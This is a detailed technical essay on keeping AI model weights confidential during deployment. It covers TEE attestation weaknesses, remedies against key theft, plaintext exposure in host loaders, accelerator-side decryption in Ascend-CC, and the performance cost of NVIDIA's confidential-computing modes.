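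The argument is much weaker for the bank. The provider wants to stop the bank from reading the weights, but the bank owns the room, employs the technicians and decides who watches the cameras. Under the vendors' threat model, the provider has to trust the bank with the physical hardware, which gives the bank everything it needs to take the key. RAND reported that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, 78,000 times the cost of the TEE.fail equipment. A contract, an audit or the fear of a lawsuit may well deter the bank, but the provider would then be relying on those rather than on the TEE.

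Product descriptions can hide this problem. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* lists the cloud provider among those who can't access a customer's data, but further down it lists "attacks requiring deep physical access" as a remaining risk. Both statements can be true only if the cloud provider doesn't use the physical access it has. The service protects users' prompts, but a model owner faces the same problem.

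A government can also pressure the operator or the chipmaker. The Ritual engineer speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every chip they sell, and that a court or agency could compel them to hand over some of those keys. Nobody has shown that this is possible, but a laboratory defending its weights against states would have to consider it, because a state with the keys could forge reports without touching a server.

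### Which remedy addresses which failure

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking certificates | A signing key that the vendor knows is stolen | A theft nobody has noticed |
| Minimum firmware version | Firmware flaws that the vendor has fixed | Interposers, or forged versions on EPYC Milan |
| Removing old measurements | Approved images with known flaws | Flaws nobody has reported |
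| Short-lived authorisation | Machines still running a withdrawn image | Copies of the key or weights already made |
| Proof of location | Machines in an attacker's own laboratory | An attack by the operator of the approved building |
| Registered machines | Stolen keys and relayed reports from other machines | An attack on a registered machine |
| Physical controls | Interposers | Software attacks |
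| Refusal tests | Verifier errors | Forged reports with valid signatures |

Revocation works only after someone reports that a signing key was stolen. The thief has good reason to hide the theft, and a forged attestation report looks the same as a real one. Revocation is still necessary for keys that are leaked publicly, but it works only if the verifier regularly downloads new revocation lists.

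Requiring a minimum firmware version helps protect against software flaws. In 2025 researchers found that AMD's processors checked the signatures on microcode updates incorrectly, which let attackers load malicious ones. AMD released a fix and made it visible in the attestation report, so owners can refuse machines that lack it. Shen and Qin say AMD also responded to a group of software attacks, including Fabricked, with updates that raise the version number. These updates don't protect owners who haven't raised the minimum in the release policy, because an attacker could keep using the old firmware.

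If authorisation is short-lived, as with WCM's regular renewals, machines running a withdrawn image lose their permission at the next renewal, and approved software then stops serving the model. Expiry has almost no effect on a forger, who needs to obtain the data key only once.

Proof of location is still at an early stage. Intel has published a mechanism called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular CPU. The Ritual engineer considers it the most important near-term development. However, when the review appeared, Intel had not released the tools for it and AMD had announced nothing similar. A separate project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to confirm which company holds a given machine. It plans to add a cryptographic check, based on the design in *Proof of Cloud* (2025), that ties the CPU's report to a TPM in the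 data centre.

Registering machines is stricter and, for a model provider, probably easier. Each CPU has its own identity in the attestation evidence, so the broker can keep a list of the processors that may receive the key. An attacker who steals a signing key from a second-hand server can't use it to get the model's key, because the signing key belongs to a processor that isn't on the list. The Ritual engineer says that checking machines one by one doesn't scale. That is true for a blockchain network that strangers can join, but a provider that ships its model to a bank with ten servers can register them in an afternoon. The provider also has to register the GPUs and update the list when a technician replaces a failed part.

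Checking the servers' location and registration does not protect the provider from the bank, because the bank's servers are registered and in the right place. Only physical controls help. The provider can put the servers in a locked cage, hold the keys, and monitor tamper seals and cameras. Alternatively, the two parties can use a data centre that neither of them runs. Both options cost more than a software setting and lose some of the convenience of running the model on the bank's premises. If the bank refuses both, the provider should send only a model whose theft it could accept.

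## Decrypting on the host, and where plaintext first appears

After the key broker releases the data key, a program called the loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. The loader usually runs on the host's CPU, so on most servers the weights first become readable in the host's memory.

### One chunk on an ordinary server

Suppose a server without a TEE is loading the 400 GB model, which the owner encrypted in chunks of 64 MiB. Each chunk goes through the following steps:

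1. Network buffer. The network card writes incoming packets into memory that belongs to the operating system. The loader collects them and removes the TLS encryption that protected the connection. What remains is the owner's AES-GCM ciphertext. With server-side encryption there is no such inner layer, so this buffer already holds readable weights.
2. Tag check and decryption. The loader gives the chunk, its IV and the data key to a cryptographic library. For speed, many libraries check the tag and decrypt in a single pass. The first plaintext copy can therefore exist before the library has reported whether the tag is valid, and the loader has to discard that copy if the check fails.
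3. Parsing. A checkpoint stores its weights as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A header lists each tensor's name, shape, number format and position in the file. A table of 16,384 by 16,384 one-byte weights fills 256 MiB, or four chunks, so the loader may join the chunks in a larger buffer. This makes a second plaintext copy.
4. Splitting. Each of the eight accelerators needs 32 MiB of that table. If the loader divides it by rows, each part is already in one piece. If it divides the table by columns, each part consists of 16,384 strips of 2,048 bytes, and the loader gathers them into a new buffer. This is a third copy. Converting the weights to another number format can add one more.
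5. Staging buffer. An accelerator reads host memory directly, without the CPU handling each byte. The operating system must not move that memory during the transfer, so it has to be "pinned" in place. If the tensor is in ordinary memory, the driver first copies it to a pinned buffer. This is the last plaintext copy on the host before the weights reach the accelerator.

The owner can avoid most of these copies by preparing the checkpoint in advance, with one set of files per accelerator and the numbers already in the right format and order. The loader can then decrypt each chunk directly into pinned memory. Because AES-GCM plaintext is the same length as its ciphertext, the loader can also overwrite the ciphertext in place. But the host must still hold at least one plaintext copy if the CPU does the decryption.

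An attacker needs much the same privileges to read any of these buffers. Code running inside the loader, such as an imported Python package, needs no further permission. Another program running under the same account can often read the loader's memory through the operating system's debugging interface, although many versions of Linux restrict this. The server's administrator can read the memory of every program, including those in containers. If the server is a virtual machine, whoever runs the hypervisor can copy all of its memory without logging in. Devices can also read the pinned buffer if the operating system allows them to.

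The data key is in the same memory. For AES-256, the library expands the key to 240 bytes, which it uses throughout the load. The first 32 of those bytes are normally the key itself. An attacker who already has the ciphertext can use them to decrypt all 400 GB elsewhere, without copying any weights from the server.

### What streaming in chunks can and can't do

A simple loader could decrypt the entire checkpoint in host memory before sending anything to the accelerators. The host would then hold 400 GB of plaintext, possibly for minutes. A streaming loader decrypts and sends a few chunks at a time, reusing their buffers. With eight buffers of 64 MiB, it holds at most 512 MiB of plaintext, about 0.13% of the model. At 10 GB per second, a new chunk arrives every 7 milliseconds and the load takes 40 seconds.

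This helps against an attacker who sees the memory only once. For example, if the loader crashes and the operating system saves a copy of its memory for debugging, the copy contains only a small part of the weights, but probably also the data key. To ensure that a single memory dump exposes at most one shard, the owner can encrypt each of eight 50 GB shards with its own data key, and the loader can wipe each key before requesting the next.

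Streaming hardly hinders an administrator who has access throughout the load, because all of the weights pass through the same buffers. The administrator can pause the loader after every chunk to copy the buffer, or restart the load as often as they like, so they don't have to copy at 10 GB per second. Separate shard keys don't help, since the administrator can collect all eight.

After loading, the weights remain in the accelerators' memory, where the host can still read them unless a confidential mode blocks access. On an ordinary server, streaming therefore protects mainly against accidents and short break-ins.

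### Five places to decrypt

An owner who doesn't trust the host's administrators has to move decryption somewhere they can't reach. The table compares five designs. The last uses a bare-metal server, a physical server that a customer rents whole, with no hypervisor run by the provider.

| Design | Where plaintext first appears after storage | Who can read it there | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
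| Server-side decryption | The storage operator's machines | The storage operator, and anyone whose login may read the file | The storage service and its logins, then everything in the next row |
| Client-side decryption on an ordinary host | The loader's memory | The host's administrators, the hypervisor's operator, and intruders with their privileges | The host, the hypervisor, the loader and everyone who administers them |
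| Decryption inside a CVM | The CVM's encrypted memory | Software inside the CVM with access to the loader's memory | The CPU and its firmware, the whole CVM image, the verifier and the accelerator |
| Decryption only inside the accelerator | The accelerator's memory, after the host has lost access | The accelerator's firmware and the programs it runs | The accelerator, its firmware and the key exchange |
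| Dedicated bare-metal server under attestation | The server's memory, if the CPU decrypts | The owner's software and administrators | The hardware and firmware, the attestation, and the owner's own software and staff |

The first two designs let people who run the host read the weights. The other three are meant to exclude the infrastructure operator, but they differ greatly in how much software can still reach the plaintext. None of them excludes an operator who can physically compromise the protected hardware.

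### Decryption inside a CVM

In a CVM, the loader performs the same steps but decrypts the chunk in memory that the hypervisor can't read. The host can still download the files and pass them to the CVM, because they are encrypted. For this design, NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access plaintext weights, prompts, responses or the intermediate results of a computation to be inside the attested boundary.

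An operator can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose an operator runs ten copies of a model and adds a caching program on the host so that the copies don't each have to download the same 400 GB. Caching ciphertext is harmless, but if the program also decrypts the shards to save each CVM the work, it puts the plaintext weights in memory that the operator can read. The same applies to a host program that converts number formats or splits tensors between accelerators.

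The last step also changes, because the accelerator can't read the CVM's private memory directly. The loader encrypts the weights again and passes them through a bounce buffer, which the host can see, to the accelerator, which decrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic classify this as a design with two TEEs, one on the CPU and one on the accelerator. The processors decrypt 400 GB from storage, encrypt it for the transfer and decrypt it again on arrival, so each load involves 1.2 TB of cryptographic work.

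NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* describes the GPU as part of the CVM's TEE. That is fair as far as the operator is concerned, who should be unable to read data on either the CPU or the GPU. But it obscures the fact, which matters to the model owner, that plaintext exists on both kinds of chip, each with its own firmware and possible flaws.

Some accelerators have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to attach such a device to a CPU's TEE, using hardware that lets only the TEE communicate with it. One version uses write-only memory, a region of the accelerator's memory where the TEE can write weights but only the accelerator can read them. The weights cross the connection unencrypted, however, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is not airtight. It also needs memory isolation inside the accelerator and a way to switch off its debugging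 features.

A CVM doesn't protect the weights from its own administrator account, so the approved image should have no login at all.

### Keeping the host out of it

The alternative is to leave the weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this end-to-end parameter transfer. The accelerator either generates the decryption key itself or gets it from a KMS that has checked the accelerator's attestation report. Programs on the CPU never receive the key and act only as a "router" for data they can't read, so only the accelerator needs a TEE.

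OpenAI called for hardware of this kind in May 2024. It proposed giving each GPU a cryptographic identity, so that an owner could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and keep them encrypted until they were loaded there.

This means the owner no longer has to trust the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the CPU's TEE. An attacker who takes over the loader on the host gets only ciphertext. The recent attacks on Intel and AMD processors would also matter much less, because the CPU holds neither the decrypted weights nor the key.

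But the host can no longer join, convert or split the tensors as it did in steps 3 and 4, because it can't read them. Either the owner has to prepare the files for a specific kind of accelerator, or the accelerator's firmware has to include a parser. A file prepared for eight chips may need to be prepared again for sixteen.

### How Ascend-CC worked

*ASCEND-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, July 2024) shows how to do this on an existing chip. The research prototype uses modified firmware on Huawei's Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU). Dhar and colleagues knew of only two earlier designs that trusted nothing on the host, one for FPGAs (reprogrammable chips) and one for an accelerator from the British company Graphcore. The Graphcore design needed extensive hardware changes, while ASCEND-CC needed none.

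The model owner first compiles the model in a trusted environment. The compiled model contains the weights, a description of the layers, and small programs for operations such as matrix multiplication. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs. The host needs the layer description to schedule the work, so the owner leaves it readable but replaces the operation names with random strings. The host can still see the number of programs and their sizes, which may reveal something about the architecture.

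Loading then proceeds as follows:

1. The owner and the chip agree on a key. The chip uses a secret built in at the factory and a measurement of its firmware, so a chip with altered firmware can't pass as a genuine one.
2. The host copies the encrypted model into the accelerator's memory and writes a list of tasks for it to perform.
3. The host gives the command to run the model. Before doing anything else, the firmware removes the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the task list and the user's data.
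4. The firmware checks that the task list uses the right programs in the right order.
5. General-purpose processor cores on the chip decrypt the weights in place.
6. The chip runs the model, encrypts the answer with the user's key, and gives the host access to the encrypted answer only.

Step 3 must come before step 5 because if the firmware decrypted the weights first, the host could read them in the short time before it lost access. The host might also try to interrupt the chip between the two steps. The firmware therefore starts decryption only after its memory manager confirms that the host's access is gone, and it stops if the confirmation fails. It clears the model from memory before giving the host access to that region again.

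The host can't read the weights, but it writes the list of tasks, so it could add one that copies part of the weights into the answer. Step 4 prevents this. In Ascend-CC, the owner computes an authentication code over the whole sequence of programs, using the key it shares with the chip. If the host adds, removes or reorders a program, the code no longer matches. Thiergart and colleagues raised the same problem for future accelerators.

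Dhar and colleagues consider a dishonest host and a dishonest user separately, but in the bank example the bank is both host and user. If a host copies weights into an answer, it gets ciphertext that only the user can decrypt. The bank, however, also has the key to the answers. Their informal security analysis doesn't examine this combination, so a provider would have to test it before shipping a model to such a customer.

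Decryption slowed loading but usually had little effect on inference, because the weights stay decrypted until the model is unloaded. For GPT-Neo, a small model with 125 million parameters, the setup overhead was 50% to 71%. During inference, the Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, generally ran less than 0.1% slower. GPT-Neo ran 16% slower with an input of 50 tokens but only 0.91% slower with 2,000, because the fixed overhead of encryption is a smaller share of a longer computation.

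The four cores that did the decryption processed 6.1 GB per second in 1 KB pieces, and about 1.6 GB per second in larger pieces, which overfilled their shared cache. At those speeds, decrypting one accelerator's 50 GB share of the example model would take about 8 and 31 seconds respectively, which is acceptable for a server that loads a model once a day. However, the prototype used 128-bit keys, and the 256-bit keys that RAND recommends for stored weights require more computation.

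In the prototype, the owner encrypts the model with a key shared with one chip, so an owner with hundreds of chips would have to encrypt 400 GB separately for each. It would be simpler to store one set of encrypted files and send each approved chip the same data key over its own encrypted session, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's version with a KMS allows.

The prototype is also small by current standards. The chip has 32 GB of memory, and the largest model Dhar and colleagues tested had 13 billion parameters. The 400 GB example would need at least thirteen such chips, and the owner would also have to protect the connections between them.

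Trusting only the accelerator still means trusting a fair amount of code. The Ascend chip has a control processor that runs its own small version of Linux, with drivers and a memory manager. A flaw there could expose the weights, just as a flaw in a CVM's operating system could. But the accelerator's firmware has fewer functions than a general server, and the owner doesn't have to trust the server as well.

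### What has become available since

None of the commercial accelerators that Thiergart and colleagues discussed in March 2026 met their requirements for this design. NVIDIA's reference designs for CVMs and confidential containers both release the model key into protected memory on the host.

Support for confidential computing also varies by manufacturer. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an undated post by the blogger elsiejang1 that refers to events of November 2025, reports that Google's TPUs did not yet support it. That may have changed, but the post also points out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's, Google's and NVIDIA's chips, each with its own security architecture. If an owner loads the same weights on all three, a thief can attack whichever offers the least protection. The owner can limit this risk by encrypting a separate copy for each kind of chip with its own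 data key, but the decrypted weights are the same on all of them.

### Dedicated bare-metal servers

On 21 October 2026, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal for AI laboratories that run their models in other companies' data centres. According to Jiemian News' *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, the developer gets a dedicated server and manages its software. Hardware isolation, attestation and access control protect the weights in memory and while the model runs. Cohere plans to use Confidential Bare Metal in Model Vault, and Google Cloud is extending support to its machines with NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a system that connects 72 GPUs in one rack.

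NVIDIA says on its product page that model owners operate and verify the environment themselves, which keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. The page doesn't explain how this works or specify which component enforces the boundary, what the attestation report covers, or whether the host's memory is encrypted. Jiemian News names the three kinds of protection without describing them.

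Even without those details, we can infer what has to replace a CVM. A CVM protects the owner's software from a hypervisor that the provider controls. On a bare-metal server, the provider has no hypervisor under the owner's operating system, so that threat is gone. The trust boundary becomes the entire server, and the owner has to make sure that nothing else on it belongs to the provider or a previous customer.

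The provider still has several ways into the server. It can start the server with a modified operating system, which attestation should reveal. It can use the management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard that restarts the server and updates its firmware remotely. It can also control a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, which may be able to read host memory directly unless the owner's operating system restricts it. An attestation report that covers only the operating system and the GPUs would miss the management controller and the DPU.

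The cloud company Lambda sells bare-metal servers that offer a partial comparison. They have no hypervisor, and customers can use the server's TPM to attest the whole software stack. Lambda also runs its DPUs in a mode that makes them inaccessible from the customer's operating system, which protects the DPUs from the customer. A model owner would also need assurance that the DPUs can't read the server's memory. Lambda's design is separate from NVIDIA's, so it doesn't show how Confidential Bare Metal handles this problem.

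If the loader decrypts on the CPU of a bare-metal server, the steps are the same as on the ordinary server and plaintext appears in the same buffers, but different people have the privileges to read them. The provider's staff have no login to the machine, while the owner's administrators do, unless the owner uses an image that doesn't allow logins. The design therefore suits a laboratory that trusts its own staff more than its cloud company, though it does little to protect against a dishonest employee of the laboratory.

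It is also a poor fit for a bank that wants to run the model itself. The provider would have to operate a server in the bank's building and keep the bank's administrators out of it. The bank may accept this if it only needs the model's answers, but the provider's software would then handle the bank's data in plaintext. A CVM with an image that both parties have reviewed works better when neither trusts the other.

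Bare metal also gives the owner more to maintain than a CVM does. With a CVM, the provider maintains the host's operating system and the owner supplies an image. On bare metal, the owner maintains the drivers and kernel and applies security updates on every server, and needs new approved measurements whenever any of these change. A large laboratory already does this work on its own machines.

### When the loader is the attacker

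In all five designs, a program receives both the ciphertext and the key, and the encryption doesn't limit what that program does with the decrypted weights. If an attacker controls the program, the hardware protects the attacker's code just as it would have protected the owner's. It stops administrators from reading the memory from outside, but it also stops security tools that might have noticed the theft.

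An attacker can compromise the loader while the owner is still building it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the build environment a lucrative target because malicious code inserted there ends up in the TEE. If the owner calculates the approved measurement from the tampered build, the verifier will accept that build. They cite a 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showing that the build tools for Intel's SGX came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so anyone who controlled the connection could have replaced them. Modern AI software gives an attacker many more opportunities, since a loader may include Python, PyTorch, a container base image and dozens of smaller libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs.

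An attacker can also take over a legitimate loader while it runs. Checking the signature on the weights before parsing them protects the parser, but the loader processes other data first. It looks up the address of the KMS, opens a TLS connection and reads the reply. The host carries all of this traffic, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that an attacker there can pose as a server and exploit a bug in the client code for any of these steps. The malicious reply arrives before the data key does, so the attacker can wait inside the CVM until the loader decrypts the first chunk.

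Older PyTorch checkpoints add a further risk because they can contain code that runs when a program opens the file. A valid signature shows that the file came from the owner, but someone could still have tampered with it before the owner signed it. Formats such as safetensors avoid this problem because they contain only a header and numbers.

The owner can limit the damage from a bug in the loader by splitting it into two programs. The first communicates with the outside and handles only ciphertext. The second has no network access, and it decrypts the chunks and sends them to the accelerator. The second program must also make the attestation request and unwrap the data key, so that the first never holds the key. An attacker who exploits a bug in the TLS client then controls only the first program. To reach the weights, they need another flaw, either in the channel between the two programs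 or in the kernel they share.

Restricting the network helps too, but only if the list of permitted destinations is short and up to date. In AWS Nitro Enclaves, a settings file on the host lists the services that the TEE may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that owners may make this list too broad or forget to update it when the software changes. A host administrator can also edit it, so it can't be the only restriction. Even if every other connection is closed, an inference server has to send answers to its users, and a malicious loader that can alter those answers could hide pieces of the weights in them.

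If the weights are decrypted only in the accelerator, a hostile program on the host can't expose them, but the accelerator's firmware still can. In Ascend-CC, the decryption code is part of that firmware, and users can't replace it. However, if the manufacturer's build server is compromised, malicious firmware will carry a genuine signature, and the owner usually can't recompile the firmware to compare it. A CVM's loader is larger and more exposed, but the owner can read its source, build it independently and remove anything the loader doesn't need.

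## Moving the weights into accelerator memory

After decrypting a chunk, the host sends it to the accelerator over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and the other devices in a server. Each GPU in an eight-GPU server normally has its own PCIe link, so in the running example each link carries 50 GB.

### The unprotected copy

On an ordinary server, the loader leaves the weights in pinned host memory and gives the GPU their address. A copy engine, a part of the GPU that only moves data, then copies them to HBM. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a rate of 51.6 GB/s for NVIDIA's B200, so 50 GB takes about a second.

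The weights cross the PCIe link in plaintext. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a 2021 attack called Hermes, in which a passive observer of PCIe traffic could reconstruct a neural network's architecture and exact weights without running any software on the server. Hermes exploited the orderly way software loads a model, with each layer in one large block and the layers in the order the model uses them.

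The host can also read the weights after they arrive. A PCIe device lets the CPU read parts of its memory through a range of addresses, and administrators can use this range to read the HBM of an ordinary GPU. Protecting the weights therefore requires both encrypting the traffic and having the GPU block this access.

### NVIDIA's protected copy

In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the weights reach the GPU through an encrypted bounce buffer. NVIDIA says the driver inside the CVM handles this transfer together with the GPU.

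Two works describe the process in detail. One is a white paper, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The other is an outside analysis of the H100 by Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the later version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. Together they give this sequence:

1. Start. The GPU boots in confidential mode and runs only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature. It reserves most of its HBM as a protected region, and a firewall closes the host's window onto that region.
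2. Session. The driver and the GPU's firmware open a session using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating a device and agreeing on keys. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties work out the same secret from messages that anyone may read. The GPU also has to prove its identity, because the host carries the messages. Otherwise the host could agree on one secret with the driver and another with the GPU, and read everything in between.
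3. Keys. Both sides derive a set of keys from the shared secret. The H100 uses 44, of which 32 belong to the copy engines. Data going to the GPU and data coming back have different keys.
4. Attestation. The driver allows programs to run on the GPU only after the GPU has passed attestation.
5. Encryption. The CPU encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM and a 256-bit key, then puts the ciphertext and its tag in the bounce buffer.
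6. Decryption. A copy engine fetches the piece, checks the tag and decrypts the piece into the protected region of HBM.
7. Use. The GPU's compute engines read the plaintext from HBM. Once an engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from any memory outside. A program on the GPU therefore can't write the weights to a place where the host could read them.

The host can copy or alter the bounce buffer, but it sees only ciphertext, and an altered piece fails its tag check. A replayed piece fails too, because each side derives the IV from its own count of the pieces, and the receiver's count has since increased. In the B200 tests, the driver used pieces of about 517 KB, so a 50 GB load takes about 97,000 pieces, far below AES-GCM's limits.

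The host can still record the SPDM handshake and the ciphertext, then decrypt the weights later if a quantum computer is ever able to break the Diffie-Hellman exchange. Protecting the data key with ML-KEM doesn't prevent this, because the weights are encrypted under a different key when they cross the bounce buffer. An owner worried about this attack should ask whether the GPU's session also supports a post-quantum key exchange.

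The protected copy also prevents the shortcut of decrypting each chunk directly into pinned memory. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential VMs on their system don't support pinned buffers, so the driver always has to encrypt the data into its own bounce buffer.

### What leaks around the encrypted data

Gu and colleagues identified six kinds of traffic between the CVM and the GPU, each with its own protection, and looked for gaps in those protections. The leaks they found expose information about the traffic more than its contents.

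The most serious weakness involves the commands that the driver sends to the GPU's management processor. The driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves most of the queue information in plaintext. A hostile host can watch commands enter and leave the queue. It might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder them by changing the positions recorded in the queue. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the queue information too.

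The researchers also timed 4,394 memory transfers through the management processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so the host may be able to estimate a transfer's size from its duration. The signal that reports when the GPU has finished erasing memory has no protection either, which matters when a model is unloaded.

None of these leaks gives the host any weights, but the analysis is weakest on the route the weights take. CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on its GPUs, performs the main copy, and much of its code is closed source. Gu and colleagues therefore rated both the secrecy and the integrity of this route as unknown, although they observed CUDA using the copy engines' keys.

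Asad and Grunseid copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the CPU and measured how much data passed through the decryption function of OpenSSL, the cryptographic library that the driver uses. The total was 8.44 GiB, which is further evidence that the bulk data travels encrypted, at least in that direction. A model load uses the same mechanism in reverse.

Gu and colleagues disclosed their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper reports no response from the company.

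### Encrypting the link instead

Newer hardware can use two standards to avoid the bounce buffer. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a CVM check a device and accept it as trusted, after which the device can read the CVM's private memory. IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts data on the PCIe link in hardware.

With these standards, the CVM still decrypts the files, but the driver doesn't have to encrypt the weights again. The GPU fetches them directly from private memory, and the hardware encrypts them only while they are on the link. This saves the CPU a pass over all 400 GB and keeps the ciphertext out of memory that the host can read. It also removes a source of mistakes. Gu and colleagues point out that with a bounce buffer, developers have to decide which data to protect and may leave something out, such as the unencrypted queue information.

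But TDISP requires the owner to trust the GPU more. A GPU with malicious firmware could read private memory in the CVM, which may include the data key, whereas with a bounce buffer it can read only what the driver sends it. The added risk to the weights is small because the GPU receives its share of them either way, but with TDISP one malicious GPU out of eight could get more than its own 50 GB.

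The main obstacle is availability, because the CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the standards. Intel's version is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. NVIDIA's white paper limits link encryption to Blackwell GPUs with a compatible CPU, firmware and driver, and in one place describes it as a future option. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) listed single-GPU confidential mode for the H100's generation, the B200 and the RTX PRO 6000 "with a Bounce Buffer". In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their B200 system. An owner planning a deployment should assume a bounce buffer unless the supplier can demonstrate link encryption.

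### How fast the protected copy is

Asad and Grunseid's study has the most detailed measurements of this overhead on Blackwell. They ran every test twice on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, once in a TDX virtual machine with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine with that mode off. The disks, model files and GPUs stayed the same, so any difference in the results should come from the protection.

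These measurements come from employees of Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing vendor with an interest in reporting low numbers. They exclude attestation and the time a CVM takes to start, so they don't cover the whole wait before a new server can answer requests.

The protected copy reached about 10 GB/s per GPU, but only in large pieces:

| Size of each transfer | Speed with protection on |
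|---|---|
| 4 KB | 0.13 GB/s |
| 64 KB | 1.86 GB/s |
| 1 MB | 7.21 GB/s |
| 64 MB | 9.64 GB/s |

Setting up the encryption adds a few microseconds to every transfer, regardless of size, and accounts for most of the time a small transfer takes. A loader that sent its 50 GB in 4 KB pieces would need more than six minutes. If a table of weights has to be divided by columns, the loader should therefore gather the strips into a large buffer before sending them.

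Using more CPU threads doesn't speed up the encrypted copy to a GPU. One thread and four threads both copied 10.2 GB/s, while eight copied 7.8 GB/s and sixteen copied 5.4 GB/s. NVIDIA's software handles the encryption for each GPU's session on a single CPU core, so additional threads compete for that core. One core can encrypt at most about 13.9 GB/s, and the copy reaches 72% of that. Loading several GPUs at once increases total throughput because each GPU has its own session.

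NVIDIA advises owners to use OpenSSL 3.5.0 or newer, which makes better use of the processor's wide instructions, and says systems with bounce buffers gain the most. Loading may be slower than these figures if the CVM image has an older version.

In the study's section on the links between GPUs, Asad and Grunseid give the protected speed from CPU to GPU as 3.5 GB/s, without explaining why it differs from the 10 GB/s they measured elsewhere. The higher figure is better supported because it appears in two separate sets of measurements, but an owner should test the actual server before relying on it.

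### How long the 400 GB model takes to load

Suppose the encrypted files are in object storage and the server has a 100 Gb/s network connection, which can carry at most 12.5 GB/s. The table shows how long each step takes on its own, using copy speeds from the B200 study.

| Step | Combined speed | Time for 400 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch over the network | 12.5 GB/s | 32 s |
| Decrypt the files on one CPU core | 13.9 GB/s | 29 s |
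| Decrypt the files on eight cores | 111 GB/s | 3.6 s |
| Protected copy, all eight GPUs at once | 80 GB/s | 5 s |
| Protected copy, one GPU after another | 10 GB/s | 40 s |
| Unprotected copy, all eight GPUs at once | 413 GB/s | 1 s |

The network is the bottleneck. A streaming loader overlaps the steps, so the whole load takes little more than 32 seconds and the protected copy adds almost no time. A loader that runs the steps one after another and decrypts on eight cores takes about 41 seconds, or about 37 with an unprotected copy.

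If the loader fills the GPUs one at a time, the protected copy takes 40 seconds and becomes the slowest step. Filling them in parallel takes five seconds, but the copy would still be the slowest step on an 800 Gb/s network, which delivers the files in four. At the study's lower figure of 3.5 GB/s, the parallel copy takes about 14 seconds, which is still less than half the time the 100 Gb/s network needs.

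These figures are best cases. The copy speeds come from tests on a single GPU, and eight sessions running together may slow each other down. In a CVM, network data also passes through a separate bounce buffer, and TLS decryption requires another pass over the 400 GB. Even so, encryption accounts for only a small part of the wait. An owner who wants faster starts should first look at the network, attestation and CVM startup, the last two of which nobody measured.

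### What the protection costs while the model runs

The slow PCIe copy hardly affects a running model, because the weights stay in HBM. But if a server keeps part of the model in host memory and fetches it during inference, every fetch runs at the lower speed.

Confidential mode also slows the model while it runs. It adds about 12 microseconds to each command the CPU sends to the GPU, and a model may need nearly 200 commands to produce one round of tokens. Copying each new token back to the CPU can also make the GPU wait. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 34% to 39% on one GPU with an unmodified version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models. After they bundled the commands and moved the token copy to a separate thread, the loss almost disappeared in a single-GPU test with another model.

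Some of the slowdown remains when a model runs on several GPUs, because Blackwell also encrypts NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, with 32 requests at a time, prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 2,048. Protection reduced throughput by about 3% on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four. With answers of only 256 tokens, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and this stage takes up a larger share of the total time when answers are short.

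NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test of a 397-billion-parameter version of Qwen at one byte per weight, which is almost exactly the size of the running example. On the newer B300, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on the load. NVIDIA's headline claim of up to 98% of normal performance describes the better results.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), who work at Mozilla's Anonym, outside the confidential-computing industry, found a larger slowdown on the H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, they ran two smaller models on one of Google's confidential machines and reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%. They calculated those gaps as a share of the lower, protected throughput; measured against the unprotected server, as in the other two studies, the losses are 15% and 17%.

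They recommend reserving 15% to 25% more capacity. They did no detailed profiling, so they can't tell whether the older GPU or the software caused the loss. I suspect the software caused a good part of it, given how much the software changes helped on the B200. An owner using Blackwell GPUs can plan for a loss of a few percent, but only after checking that the serving program includes the fixes.

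### Between the accelerators

The example model needs eight GPUs, so data also travels between them. On servers with eight H100s or H200s, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode assigns all the GPUs and the four switches between them to one CVM. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs, but not traffic between the GPUs over NVLink. Blackwell encrypts both, for up to eight GPUs in a CVM.

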